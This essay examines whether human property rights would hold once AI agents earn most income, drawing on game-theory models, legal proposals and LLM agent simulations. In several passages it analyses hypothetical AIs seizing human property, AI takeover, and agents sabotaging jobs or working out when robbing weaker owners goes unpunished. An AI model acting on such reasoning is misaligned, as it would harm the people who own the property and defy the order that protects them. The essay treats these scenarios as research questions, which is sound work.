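# Whether property rights would hold in an economy that includes AI agents

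## The question and where it came from

Artificial intelligence may come to do most paid work better and more cheaply than people do. People would then need something other than wages to live on, and one common answer is property, such as land, houses, bonds and shares in the companies that run the AIs. How safely people could rely on property depends on whether property rights would hold in an economy that includes AI agents. An AI agent is software that takes a general instruction, makes its own plan and carries it out, which can include buying and selling.

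The question concerns an economy in which AI systems produce nearly everything and bring in most of the income, while humans hold legal title to property. Human labour may earn little or nothing. A person or an older AI becomes obsolete when they can no longer earn anything by working, because newer systems do the work more cheaply.

Ownership would matter more than it does now if people could no longer earn wages. A hypothetical household that earns 50,000 a year in wages and 5,000 in dividends would lose an eleventh of its income if somebody took its shares, but it could keep working and save to buy more. If its wages were zero, the same theft would take all its income and leave it no way to rebuild. The household would also have lost a form of protection, because anyone who needs a person's work has a reason to keep that person alive and willing, and nobody would need its work any more.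 It would have to rely on others to honour its title to the shares. Secure property rights give no direct help to people who own nothing, who would have to depend on owners or the state.

A retired bus driver who owns twelve parking spaces behind a block of flats and lives on the rent is a **rentier**, someone who lives on income from property and sells no labour. He has a **property right** in each space, which means he has a claim to use it, keep others out and transfer it, and the people around him generally respect that claim. A stranger who leaves a car in one space overnight possesses that space until morning, but nobody thinks he owns it. **Expropriation** means taking an owner's property without consent or full payment, by force or by changing the law. The residents would be expropriating the driver if they chained off the spaces and kept them, or got the law changed so that the spaces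 passed to the building without payment.

On most days nothing like that happens, even though no guard stands in the car park. Each driver uses his own space because that suits him as long as the others do the same. This is an **equilibrium**, a state in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. The drivers could divide the spaces in many other ways, such as by size of car or by who gets home first. They follow the painted numbers, which are a **focal point**, a solution that each party settles on because it expects the others to do so.

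If human labour lost its value, people with property would be in the bus driver's position, and many of their neighbours would be AIs.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of this subject often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether AIs would respect human property, whether AIs should own property, and whether humans would keep a large share of the world's wealth.

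Whether AIs would respect human property depends on how they behave, which their legal status does not by itself determine. An AI might steal even if it had a bank account and a lawyer, or pay for everything it takes without having any legal standing.

Whether AIs should own property is a question for lawmakers, and by late 2026 it was under active debate. An abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) describes a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca treats legal personhood for an AI as a grant of a separate pot of assets and limited liability, which caps what the owners can lose. He asks when the people behind the AI would still have enough reason to take care under such a grant. His question of who pays when an AI entity causes harm would arise even if every AI respected human property. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights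 Monster* that personhood for the most advanced AI systems would be both unjustified and disastrous. Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel has requested a bill for 2027 under which AI could not count as a person in state law, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

The share of wealth is a separate matter, because it can fall without owners losing anything. Suppose humans own the whole of an economy worth 100, the economy grows a thousandfold, and AIs earn and keep all of the growth. Humans still have their 100 and nobody has stolen from them, but their share has dropped from 100% to 0.1%. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson separated the fear that richer parties will outbid you from the fear of war and theft. Theft could take your savings. Being outbid could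 deprive you of things in fixed supply, such as a house with a sea view, but you could still have enough to live on. Hanson thought that modest savings now, together with secure property rights later, could support many surviving descendants.

Much of the debate since 2009 has been about whether AIs would respect human property. It also covers property owned by AIs, because some writers think that AIs would be more likely to respect other people's property if they had their own.

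### How the debate developed

Hanson set out the core idea in 2009, in a post called *Prefer Law to Values* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He had asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in future, and most wanted weak, low-status robots that were easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, about two dozen specialists had mostly agreed that what mattered was for robots to have the right values. Hanson disagreed with both the students and the specialists.

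If you had to leave your country and choose another, he wrote, you would want a place where people valued your skills, where the things you like were cheap, and where you had little reason to fear for your life or livelihood. You would be unlikely to choose one because its people were short and sickly, or because of how they answered a survey about their values. If you were choosing a country to retire in, it would matter much less whether the locals valued your skills, but you would still want low prices, people you like, and safety from predation.

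The two choices correspond to two eras. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, because such robots make good partners in production. Once robots are vastly more capable, people are like the retiree, with few skills to offer and mostly needing the robots to respect their property. Hanson expected humanity's "retirement income" to buy a comfortable, if not central, place in the new world, provided the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they use to keep the peace with humans. He turned this condition into advice in a later post on Overcoming Bias, where he said that humans and AIs should live intermingled, so that natural alliances include some of each, and that their shared institutions should draw as few formal distinctions between the two as possible.

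Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, made two relevant replies. In the earlier one, she agreed with Hanson that law would and should get more attention than values. Her own reason was that outsiders can check whether a powerful agent keeps a simple rule far more easily than they can check what it values. People already deal with large organisations this way. An inspector can find out whether a company gives its staff their breaks, even though outsiders can only guess at the company's real values.

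Her later reply, *We don't trade with ants* (Grace 2023), addressed the common retort that advanced AIs would not trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. She estimated that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food, less than a human cleaner costs. Humans don't make such trades, she argued, because they cannot communicate with ants, and that obstacle does not exist between humans and AIs. Her argument is about trade in services, and Hanson's retiree has none to sell, so it helps him only as long as some human work is still worth buying.

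Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, brought the question into legal scholarship with *AI Rights for Human Safety*. A philosophy archive listed their draft on 1 August 2024, and the *Virginia Law Review* published the finished article in 2026. They argue that governments should give human-level AIs the basic **private-law rights** to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, because a long run of small, profitable trades would make peace worth more to both humans and AIs than an attack. They note that corporations are non-human agents that already hold these rights.

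Guive Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights* (last edited 3 January 2026) reaches a similar proposal by a different argument. He argues that AIs that own property would have a stake in the legal system, and that they would refrain from robbing humans because each would fear being next. All owners share this danger, which can be called **mutual expropriation risk**, because a seizure from one makes later seizures from others more likely.

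Salib and Goldstein assume that AIs will want to buy human labour. Assadi says the main difference is that his argument is meant to hold when that labour is worthless and humans are "pure rentiers", like Hanson's retiree. Hanson said that people could live well in such a world if the robots kept one law for everybody, and Assadi offers a reason why they might. He limits the claim to an economy of many AIs that still have trouble coordinating with one another. It would fail if a **fast takeoff**, a rise from roughly human-level AI to overwhelming superiority within days to months, left a single AI with no other agents to worry about.

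### What AI agents do in the economy now

In late 2026, AI agents spend some money, but not much. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, the busiest shopping days of the American year, they placed about $20 million of orders through Link, a digital wallet owned by the payments company Stripe. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, takes that figure from the *New York Times* and compares it with the $40 billion that Stripe processed in total over the same days of 2025. The ratio is about one dollar in two thousand, but this is rough because the two figures come from different years and Link carries only part of Stripe's agent traffic.

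Other counts are also low. iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that agents account for 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. Accertify, a fraud-prevention firm, found agent orders at 55% of the retailers it examined, but they made up well under 1% of purchases, according to Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. Agent orders are growing fast from this small base. Coin-Turk also reports that Forter, another fraud-prevention firm, saw 115 times as many over the holiday weekend as a year earlier.

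The much larger numbers in circulation measure something else. Salesforce's forecast of $75.8 billion for the week, cited in Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*, covers sales that AI and agents "influenced". That would presumably include a television that someone buys himself after asking a chatbot which one to get.

Shoppers are wary of going further than that. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that some 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a survey by the identity-management company Okta in which 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase they had not reviewed. It also reports that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200.

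Under those caps, the agent spends from a human's account, up to a limit the human sets, and the human owns the goods. Digiday reports that Target's terms now treat anything an agent buys as a purchase the shopper authorised, so the shopper pays for the agent's mistakes. Retailers can also shut agents out. Amazon barred Muse, Meta's personal agent, from shopping on its site, though it is reportedly considering lifting the ban.

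The closest thing to an economy in which machines make their own payments is on blockchains, where software can hold and send digital currency without a bank card. According to Coin-Turk, the data firm Allium counted 68.3 million agent payments there in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in total, or about five cents each. An executive at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said in the same outlet that he sees agents' lack of wallets with money in them as the main obstacle to growth.

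The law does not yet provide for AI agents as owners. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems are themselves the property of the companies that make them. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe that markets presuppose property and contract law, which depends on knowing who the parties are. People have birth registers and identity numbers, and firms must register before they can sue or be sued in a state's courts. AI agents have no equivalent, and Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to create one. A government could require every agent that makes a contract to be registered to an identified human or firm, which would be responsible for all of the agent's actions. Or it could treat agents like corporations and let them sue and be sued in their own names, in which case each agent would need its own assets for a court to seize.

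## How property can hold without an outside enforcer

The retired bus driver could call the police if his neighbours started chaining off his parking spaces. Without the police, the courts and the land register, it is less obvious why he would keep all twelve. Economists and biologists have built several simple models of that situation. The results for a weak owner differ, mostly because the models are based on different assumptions about how much a stronger party would lose by taking his things.

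### When everyone can fight

In a contest model, no agent respects another's claims. Each agent splits its resources between making things and fighting over what everyone has made. The economist Jack Hirshleifer published a well-known version, usually called "guns versus butter", in 1988. Garfinkel and Skaperdas review this literature in *Economics of Conflict* (2006) and trace the basic idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, whose 1954 version had no visible influence at the time.

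Suppose two agents each start with 100 units of resources. They can turn each unit into one unit of goods (butter) or one unit of weapons (guns). All the butter goes into a common pot, and each agent gets a share of the pot equal to its share of the guns. You can also treat that share as the agent's chance of winning the whole pot, which is equivalent if the agent cares only about its average result.

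Complete disarmament is not an equilibrium here. If your opponent had no guns, you could take nearly everything with a single pistol, so your opponent, expecting this, would arm. When the two sides are equally good at fighting, each puts half of its 100 units of resources into guns, and the guns cancel out. Together they produce 100 units of butter and get 50 each, instead of the 100 each they would have had if neither had armed. The fraction that goes into guns is smaller when extra guns affect the result less. For example, it falls to a third if shares are proportional to the square root of guns.

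AIs and humans would probably not be equally good at fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe contests in which one side has better odds with the same number of guns, as a defender behind a wall might. The guns-versus-butter game can include this asymmetry. Let S be the stronger side's spending on guns and W the weaker side's, and let each of the stronger side's guns be e times as effective as each of the weaker side's. With e = 100 and equal spending, the stronger side would win 100 fights for every one it lost.

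The pot is then 200 − S − W, and the weaker side's share of it is W / (W + eS). Each side keeps adding guns until one more unit gains it as much through a larger share as it loses through a smaller pot. That gives one condition for each side:

- for the weaker side, eS × pot = W × (W + eS)
- for the stronger side, W × pot = S × (W + eS)

Dividing one condition by the other gives W² = eS², so the weaker side spends √e times as much on guns as the stronger side. Substituting this into either condition shows that the pot equals S + W, so half of all resources still go to fighting, whatever e is. The weaker side's share is 1/(1+√e).

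| Advantage of the stronger side (e) | Guns, stronger side | Guns, weaker side | Stronger side ends with | Weaker side ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 1.0 |

A very weak owner doesn't lose everything. It keeps about 1% when its opponent is ten thousand times as effective, but it has to spend 99 of its 100 units on defence. A rentier in this position would spend almost his whole estate on guards and live on the rest.

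Under secure property each side would have 100, so even the stronger side does worse by fighting than it would under a truce that both could trust. With equal strength, the truce would be worth 50 to each side, but at e = 10,000 it would be worth 99 to the weaker side and only 1 to the stronger. The wastefulness of war is therefore a good argument for peace between equals, but it offers little protection to a very weak owner, because nearly all of the waste falls on him.

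Being poor is different from being weak in this model. Suppose the two sides are equally good at fighting but start with 120 and 80 units. They still buy 50 guns each and end up with 50 each, so the poorer side has given up less than the richer one. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side has less butter to lose by arming, so it puts a larger fraction of what it has into guns. (The starting gap can't be too wide. In this version the poorer side needs more than a third of what the richer side has, or it runs out of resources to spend.)

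Higher productivity can also leave an agent with a smaller share. If one agent makes four times as much butter from each unit as the other and the two fight equally well, the more productive agent ends up with only a third of the pot, because it gives up four times as much butter for every gun it makes. An obsolete human would have the less productive agent's advantage in an extreme form, since he gives up no earnings when he takes up guard duty. It would be unwise to count on this advantage, because the AIs that made him obsolete would presumably be better at guard duty too.

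*Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) shows that agents in a model of this kind can cooperate without property rights, even if they meet only once. It also shows that one agent can dominate the other while they cooperate, so the weaker side could not tell from peace alone how much it would keep.

The direction of this result is more robust than the exact percentages. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how weapons translate into victories, so the 1/(1+√e) rule rests on a convenient formula that nobody had fitted to real wars. In this model, the agents have only possession backed by force. Neither has a property right in the sense used so far, because the other would take everything if it could. For possession to become property, the other side needs a reason to hold back.

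### The possessor keeps it

The biologist John Maynard Smith offered one such reason while studying why animals often settle disputes over territory without a serious fight. In his "hawk-dove" game, two animals compete for something worth V to each of them. If both fight, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C through injury. If only one fights, it takes the prize, and if neither does, they split it.

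He then added a strategy he called "bourgeois", in which an animal fights if it arrived first and gives way if it arrived second. Say the prize is worth 10, an injury is worth -30, and each animal arrives first half the time. If all the animals are bourgeois, they never fight, and each gets an average of 5 per meeting.

In a group that follows the bourgeois rule, an animal that always fights would do worse than the others. It gets 10 as the owner, because the newcomer backs off, but as a newcomer it has to fight the owner and averages (10 − 30)/2 = −10, so its overall average is 0. An animal that never fights also does worse, because it gets nothing as a newcomer and has to split the prize as an owner, for an average of 2.5. Neither type can spread, so the bourgeois rule is an equilibrium. It holds as long as the loss from an injury is greater than the value of the prize. If the loss were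 only 6, a newcomer who fought would gain 2 on average, and the rule would no longer hold.

In this game, being there first is just a cue that both sides can see. The owner is no stronger than the newcomer and doesn't need the prize more. The reverse rule, under which the newcomer always takes over, is also stable in theory, though it would be strange to live under.

The economist Robert Sugden applied this reasoning to people in the 1980s and asked why "first come, first served" is so common when other rules would also work. He answered, roughly, that it stands out and is easy to check. One of his examples comes from a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast, where people gathered driftwood after storms. Whoever reached a stretch of shore first could pile up the wood above the tide line and put two stones on top, and the others would leave it alone. If the wood was still there after two more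 high tides, anyone could take it. No official ran the system, and the two stones served as the villagers' focal point.

A convention like this can hold even when the owner is somewhat weaker than the newcomer. Suppose the newcomer would win a fight with probability q instead of one half. The newcomer gains on average by attacking when qV is greater than (1 − q)C, where V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from an injury. If V is 10 and C is 30, q must be above 75%. An owner who would lose two fights out of three is therefore still safe, because the risk of injury deters attackers, but an attacker would gain 9.6 on average against an owner who would lose 99 out of 100. The convention works well among rough equals and fails when the owner is much weaker, unless something other than the owner's resistance deters the attack.

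A rule that the possessor keeps the thing could also favour AIs over human owners. If AIs ran the factories, warehouses and data centres, they would physically possess them, while the humans would have their names on the paperwork. Driftwood under two stones is easy to recognise as someone's possession, but a share in a company is an entry in a register that people have agreed to take seriously. Human owners would therefore need a convention about titles, which requires the parties to agree on much more than who got there first.

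### Respect because there is a next time

In the hawk-dove game, the risk of injury in a fight deters robbery, while in a repeated game the deterrent is how the victim will act afterwards. Two agents deal with each other month after month, and each can seize the other's property or leave it alone. The standard way to sustain respect for property is for each agent to leave the other's alone until one of them seizes something, and never to trust the other again after that.

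Whether this works depends on four quantities:

- **c** is what an agent earns each month while both respect each other's property
- **b** is what it gets in the month when it seizes the other's property
- **p** is what it earns in every later month, once respect has broken down
- **δ** (delta) is the weight that it gives to next month's earnings compared with this month's, between 0 and 1

With steady respect, the agent gets c now, δc next month, δ²c the month after and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). If it seizes, it gets b once and p from then on, which adds up to b + δp/(1 − δ). Respect is the better choice if

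c/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δp/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives c ≥ b − δb + δp, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (b − c)/(b − p).

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from seizing. The bottom is the difference between what the thief earns in the month of the theft and what it earns in each later month. For example, suppose two AI-run trading firms have neighbouring warehouses and each earns 10 a month in peace. Emptying the other's warehouse would bring a firm 16 this month, but afterwards both would pay for guards and lose business, and each would earn 4 a month. The threshold is (16 − 10)/(16 − 4) = 0.5, so a firm that values next month's money at more than half of this month's will leave the other's warehouse alone.

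δ also includes the chance that there will be a next month. A firm that discounts the future by only 5% but has an even chance of closing down before then has a δ of about 0.48, and it would steal. The same goes for an AI that expects its developer to replace it shortly.

A very weak owner changes p. Suppose the second warehouse belongs to a pensioner who cannot retaliate or withhold anything the firm wants. After robbing him, the firm goes back to earning 10 a month, so p equals c and the threshold is 6/6 = 1. No agent with a δ below 1 is patient enough to leave his property alone. If the firm also keeps the warehouse and earns an extra 1 a month from it, p is 11 and the threshold rises to 1.2. Land, buildings and shares keep paying whoever holds them, so they are harder to defend this way than a heap of fruit.

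Other people can protect the pensioner. If every other firm in the district stops dealing with the thief, p drops back to 4 however frail the victim is, and the threshold is 0.5 again. The weak owner's safety then depends on those firms, which need a reason to act. Assadi's mutual expropriation risk is one such reason.

If the bystanders do react, people who own little are safer. If the pensioner's goods were worth only 0.5 to the firm, b would be 10.5, the threshold would fall to about 0.08, and even a very impatient firm would leave him alone. But in this economy, humans would start with title to almost everything. If b were 100, the threshold would be 90/96, or about 0.94, so only a very patient firm would leave the owner alone.

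Some evidence suggests that software can sustain this sort of cooperation without an enforcer. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms in a repeated price-setting game came to charge more than competitive prices. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. This cooperation is only partly reassuring, because customers paid higher prices as a result. Researchers also dispute the mechanism, and some think the algorithms simply stopped exploring lower prices too early.

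AIs may not need repeated dealings to cooperate. Hadfield and Koh describe work on agents that can read each other's source code before they act. Such an agent can follow the rule "cooperate if the other's code shows that it will cooperate too". In theory, this rule sustains cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where each player would ordinarily do better by cheating. Human owners cannot take part directly because they have no source code to show. They might hire an AI to hold their property, but then they have to trust that AI.

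The repeated game offers only limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, mutual robbery is also an equilibrium. If you expect your neighbour to empty your warehouse whatever you do, you may as well empty his. The inequality shows when respect for property can last, but not whether it would begin. Second, the game assumes next month looks like this month. Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss cases in which winning a fight weakens the opponent for good. In those cases, caring more about the future can make conflict more likely, because a party has more to gain from removing a rival now, even if settling would be better in the short run. Models of shifting power start from this problem.

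### The jungle

In all of these models, the strong lose something by taking, whether through injuries, lost business or spending on guns. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) assumes no such loss. It ranks agents in a strict order of strength that everybody knows, and lets a stronger agent take anything a weaker one has.

"Equilibrium in the Jungle" defines an equilibrium as a division of goods in which no agent wants anything it could take from a weaker agent or from the unclaimed goods. To show that one exists, suppose the strongest agent picks the bundle it likes best, the second strongest picks from what is left, and so on. No agent then wants anything held by a weaker one.

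Suppose there are 100 loaves and four agents who can each eat at most 40, and stronger agents can take bread from weaker ones. The strongest gets 40, the next gets 40, the third gets 20 and the weakest gets nothing. This result is stable. It is also efficient in the usual economic sense, because nobody can have more bread without somebody else having less. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, under standard assumptions, such outcomes are efficient in general. A seizure that wastes nothing can therefore leave the owner destitute and the economy still efficient, so an argument that AIs would avoid expropriation because it is inefficient must identify an actual loss, such as spending on weapons, damage or discouraged investment.

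Piccione and Rubinstein's model relies heavily on the assumption that each agent can consume only so much. They acknowledge that the strongest would otherwise get everything. They defend the assumption by pointing to physical limits on what people can consume. They accept that the desire for wealth has no such limit, but they think it comes from things like status and influence, which their model leaves out. This defence is less convincing for AIs, because a system that can turn any amount of electricity and computing hardware into more of what it is trying to achieve would always have a use for more. If AIs did have modest wants, a weak human could keep whatever they had no use for, but only until somebody stronger wanted it.

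The weak also behave differently in the jungle than in the contest. At e = 10,000, the weaker side in the contest spends 99 units fighting to keep one. In his closing comments on the jungle paper, Rubinstein points out that if everyone knows who would win, the stronger agent can persuade the weaker one to hand things over. That avoids the waste of fighting but leaves the weak owner with no say in what he keeps.

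Rubinstein calls his paper with Piccione a rhetorical exercise about how economists teach, and the two were not trying to forecast anything. In one of their examples, merchants with different amounts of gold bid for houses, and each merchant gets the same house as in a jungle where the richer merchants are also the stronger ones. The theorems that make markets look good can make a jungle look good too, so the appeal of either depends on how people came by their gold or their strength. Richter and Rubinstein (2024) return to the model in a book chapter, *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, and complain that economic theory typically ignores power.

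The model leaves out several things that could help a weak owner. Agents lose nothing by using force, and in the basic version weak agents cannot form a coalition to hold off a strong one. Production is also hard to fit into the model. Piccione observes in his closing comments that it is unclear how firms would operate in a jungle, or whether they would exist at all, because ownership has no definition there. This matters for people who hold their wealth in company shares. A strong AI could take a factory, but not "a 3% stake in the factory's future profits" if nobody honoured stakes. If AIs wanted to go on investing through companies, they would need to maintain some system of ownership among themselves, though it would not necessarily include humans.

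### Theft in the laboratory

Models like these don't show which equilibrium real agents would reach, so some researchers have run experiments in which people or programs could rob each other.

Erik Kimbrough, Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson studied property without an outside enforcer in an experiment with human subjects, published in 2010 as *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*. Each participant ran a small on-screen household that could produce two goods and earned money by consuming them together, so participants could earn more by specialising and trading. They could talk to each other in a chat window, and the software also let them take goods from each other's houses. Some groups reached an understanding through chat that members would leave each other's goods alone, and they went on to trade. Others never really stopped stealing. These results fit the repeated game,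 in which respect for property and mutual robbery are both equilibria. They provide little evidence about very weak owners, since all participants were equally able to take goods.

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with nine software agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Each agent started with 2 units of food and 10 of land and ate one unit of food a day. On its turn it could farm, offer a trade, give something away or try to rob another agent. The victim of a robbery could concede or resist, and if it resisted, the outcome depended partly on strength and partly on luck. A victim that conceded was permanently bound to the robber, which could take what it liked from then on and in return was supposed to protect the victim from all the other agents.

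The society usually began with frequent robbery and ended with every agent under a single ruler, which happened on day 21 in one of the basic runs. Across 85 runs, robbery attempts fell from 39% of all actions before the agents came under one ruler to 4% afterward, while farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade offers from 13% to 23%. Dai and colleagues read this as a small version of the account given by the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign.

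Under the rules of the simulation, a subordinate could not refuse when its superior came to take something. The weak therefore swapped many possible robbers for one whom they had no right to resist. That may well be an improvement, but it did not give them ownership of what they held, so the drop in robbery should not be treated as respect for property.

The results also depended heavily on the set-up, including the prompts and small technical settings. The prompts described the agents as self-interested, told them that they wanted peace and status, and spelled out what conceding would mean. No agent gave anything away in any run, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the instructions. When the researchers restricted the model to its most probable responses, the agents only robbed and resisted. When agents could remember only one day, a ruler took more than 90 days on average to emerge, and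 sometimes none did.

For a very weak owner, the simulation's biggest gap is that Dai and colleagues drew each agent's strength from a narrow range, so that one agent would not dominate the rest early on. Under their formula, an agent two standard deviations above the average would beat one two standard deviations below it only about 69% of the time, which corresponds to an e of roughly 2 in the contest model. The simulation shows how near-equals can end up with a ruler, but not what happens to someone who faces an opponent a hundred times as effective.

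A smaller finding is that robbers waited longer before trying again if the victim had resisted. Weak owners who always give in may therefore encourage more robberies.

Later simulations have dealt with the problem of instructions in different ways. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a grid world where an agent dies when its energy runs out. It described their surroundings and the available actions but didn't tell them to survive. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) put five small models through 30 rounds in which the agents earned energy by answering exam questions and spent it with every word they generated. An agent that ran out shut down until another agent donated some. The agents were told to maximise their own energy in half of the runs and the group's energy in the other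 half.

That one sentence in the prompt made a large difference. In the basic version, the two larger models used energy faster than they earned it and shut down in every run. Under the selfish goal, nobody donated anything to revive them. Under the group goal, they received 59 donations over five runs, and some donors gave so much that they shut down too. The agents followed the goal they had, and seem to have had no fixed attitude towards members that used more energy than they earned. If that carries over to more capable systems, how AIs treat an obsolete human might depend heavily on what the people deploying the AIs had asked for.

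The agents in this simulation could not steal, but in one set of runs Hansen and colleagues let them use 10 units of energy to sabotage a job so that nobody could earn anything from it. Only one of the five models did so, four times in all, and only under the selfish goal. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of good character, because sabotage used energy and earned none, so an agent trying to maximise its own energy had no reason to do it. The recommendations agents could make to each other before each round are more revealing. Under the selfish goal, they more often steered several others towards the same job, where the winners would have to split the reward, while not assigning themselves to it.

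*You Only Align Once* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents honour claims. It places 100 agents on a grid with two resources, sugar and spice. Half of them burn mostly sugar and half mostly spice, so they have to trade to stay alive. Either party to a trade can promise a transfer and then fail to deliver. This is a fair model of commerce between agents who need each other, but someone living off property has nothing to offer except the property itself. They also need other agents to keep respecting it for decades, whereas agents on the grid die of old age within 100 time steps. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) notes that existing simulations mostly study short-term coordination or exchange between pairs.

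Hadfield and Koh have a more general worry about applying any of this to AI agents. Several studies find that language models choose roughly as textbook economic agents would, but others dispute that the models have stable preferences at all. In one set of tests on strategic reasoning, the best model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing. Newer models are far more capable and may easily work out the payoffs of a repeated game. Better reasoning could help or hurt a weak owner, because an agent that understands why it should respect its equals can also work out when it could rob somebody weaker without consequences.

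## Why an AI might fear being expropriated next

If Assadi is right, bystanders would have a reason to defend a weak owner because they could be expropriated too. An AI that saw other AIs take everything from humans would have some evidence that its own property may be unsafe. It might then refuse to join in or to work for the AIs that did.

### The steps of the argument

Assadi thinks property serves two main purposes, and he illustrated both with everyday examples in the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. If nobody owned houses, you would have to go from door to door every evening looking for an empty one. And a restaurant owner who thinks somebody may take the restaurant tomorrow might not clean the floors today.

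From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AIs own property and have goals that last, so they have something to lose.
2. If some AIs take everything from humans, all owners become less sure of keeping what they have.
3. Any AI might be the next target, including one that took part.
4. Even an AI that nobody ever robs is worse off, because others work and invest less and there is less for it to buy.
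5. These losses are larger than the AI's share of what the humans owned, so it does better to leave human property alone.

Even if the first four steps are true, the conclusion could still fail, because the fifth depends on amounts. Assadi compares those amounts without giving figures.

The argument does not depend on AIs liking humans. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi applies it to an AI that wants only paperclips. The AI could work, invest its wages and spend the proceeds on paperclips. It would rebel only if it expected to get more paperclips that way, after allowing for the risk.

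No step in this argument relies on humans being useful, either. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) also argues that a superintelligence with no concern for human welfare might hold back, but because it wants what humans will make in the future. If people can flee to a rival AI's territory, an AI that takes too much drives them away. If they are trapped, a patient AI takes part of their output and leaves them enough to keep producing. An AI with no long-term stake in them may have to pay in advance, because people who expect to be robbed would make only enough to live on. These reasons don't protect a rentier like the retired bus driver, who has no future output to withhold.

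*Against Coercion* (2026) restates the idea for AIs that legally own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers they run on. These rights would protect AIs from each other, and if one AI tried to take over, all the others would have an immediate interest in stopping it. That is plausible for a lone attacker, but it is less clear what would happen if most AIs wanted to rob humans and promised to leave each other alone.

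### Why nobody expropriates Alaska

Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take away all of the Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win if it came to a war. *The case for AI property rights* argues that they refrain partly out of concern for Alaskans, but that the biggest reason is that nobody in the country would trust property rights afterwards.

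The gain would also be small. Divided among the roughly 340 million other Americans, $1 trillion comes to about $3,000 each. Americans own well over $100 trillion, so the other states would be risking the security of more than 99% of the country's wealth to take the rest. Humans would be a far more tempting target, because they would start out owning nearly everything.

Filan had a different objection. He said property rights are valuable because people who do useful work need them, and in 2100 humans might not do any. Alaskans work and own a lot of guns, and people in other states can easily imagine being in their place. Much smarter AIs would think none of this was true of obsolete humans.

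Assadi replied to the point about guns that insurgents often do a lot of damage even when they lose. Filan partly agreed, since insurgents could destroy more if the AIs owned more valuable things, but he added that AIs might also be far better at security. Assadi said he had no strong view on this, and his argument is stronger without the point about insurgents.

Assadi says less about how expropriation would affect work. If the other states robbed Alaska, they would lose some of what Alaskans produce. Taking a rentier's dividends stops nobody from working, so any fall in output would have to come from other owners fearing they would be next. He cites the economic collapse under War Communism, the Bolshevik confiscations of 1918 to 1921, but the Bolsheviks took property from people who were still producing.

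That leaves the resemblance between the victims and everyone else, and most of the argument depends on it.

### Weaker AIs and obsolescence

Assadi asked Filan to imagine three kinds of AI that divide up the work. All are more able than humans, but A AIs are the weakest, B AIs are in the middle and C AIs are the best. If the B and C AIs expropriated humans, the A AIs would see that they could be next.

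Filan thought the AIs had an obvious place to stop, since they could rob only those who did nothing. Humans would be doing nothing, while the A AIs would still be doing something useful, even if it was less useful than what the B and C AIs did.

Assadi replied that an AI that works today may be no use to anyone later. It would then have only its savings, like the humans, and it would not want to live under a rule that owners who don't work can be robbed. Assadi's essay has the AIs reason "first they came for the humans", after the lines by the Lutheran pastor Martin Niemöller. Niemöller supported Hitler at first and became a dissident when the regime began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. His example supports Assadi's point that who counts as a victim can change, and shows that an intelligent person may fail to see this until it happens.

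Filan accepted the logic for a world in which AIs keep improving, which he found fairly plausible. But fear protects humans only if it affects the AIs that could carry out the seizure. If B and C AIs can manage without A AIs, the A AIs' fear doesn't matter much. The B and C AIs would have to expect to become obsolete themselves.

The fear of being expropriated next may not restrain AIs if progress has a known end. Suppose everyone knows that D AIs, which don't exist yet, will be the best anyone can ever build. D AIs will have no successors to fear, so they will rob the C AIs if it pays, however the C AIs treated humans. The C AIs then gain nothing by setting a good example, so they have no reason to spare the B AIs. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, until no AIs have a reason to spare humans. Restraint can survive only if each generation thinks another may well follow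 it.

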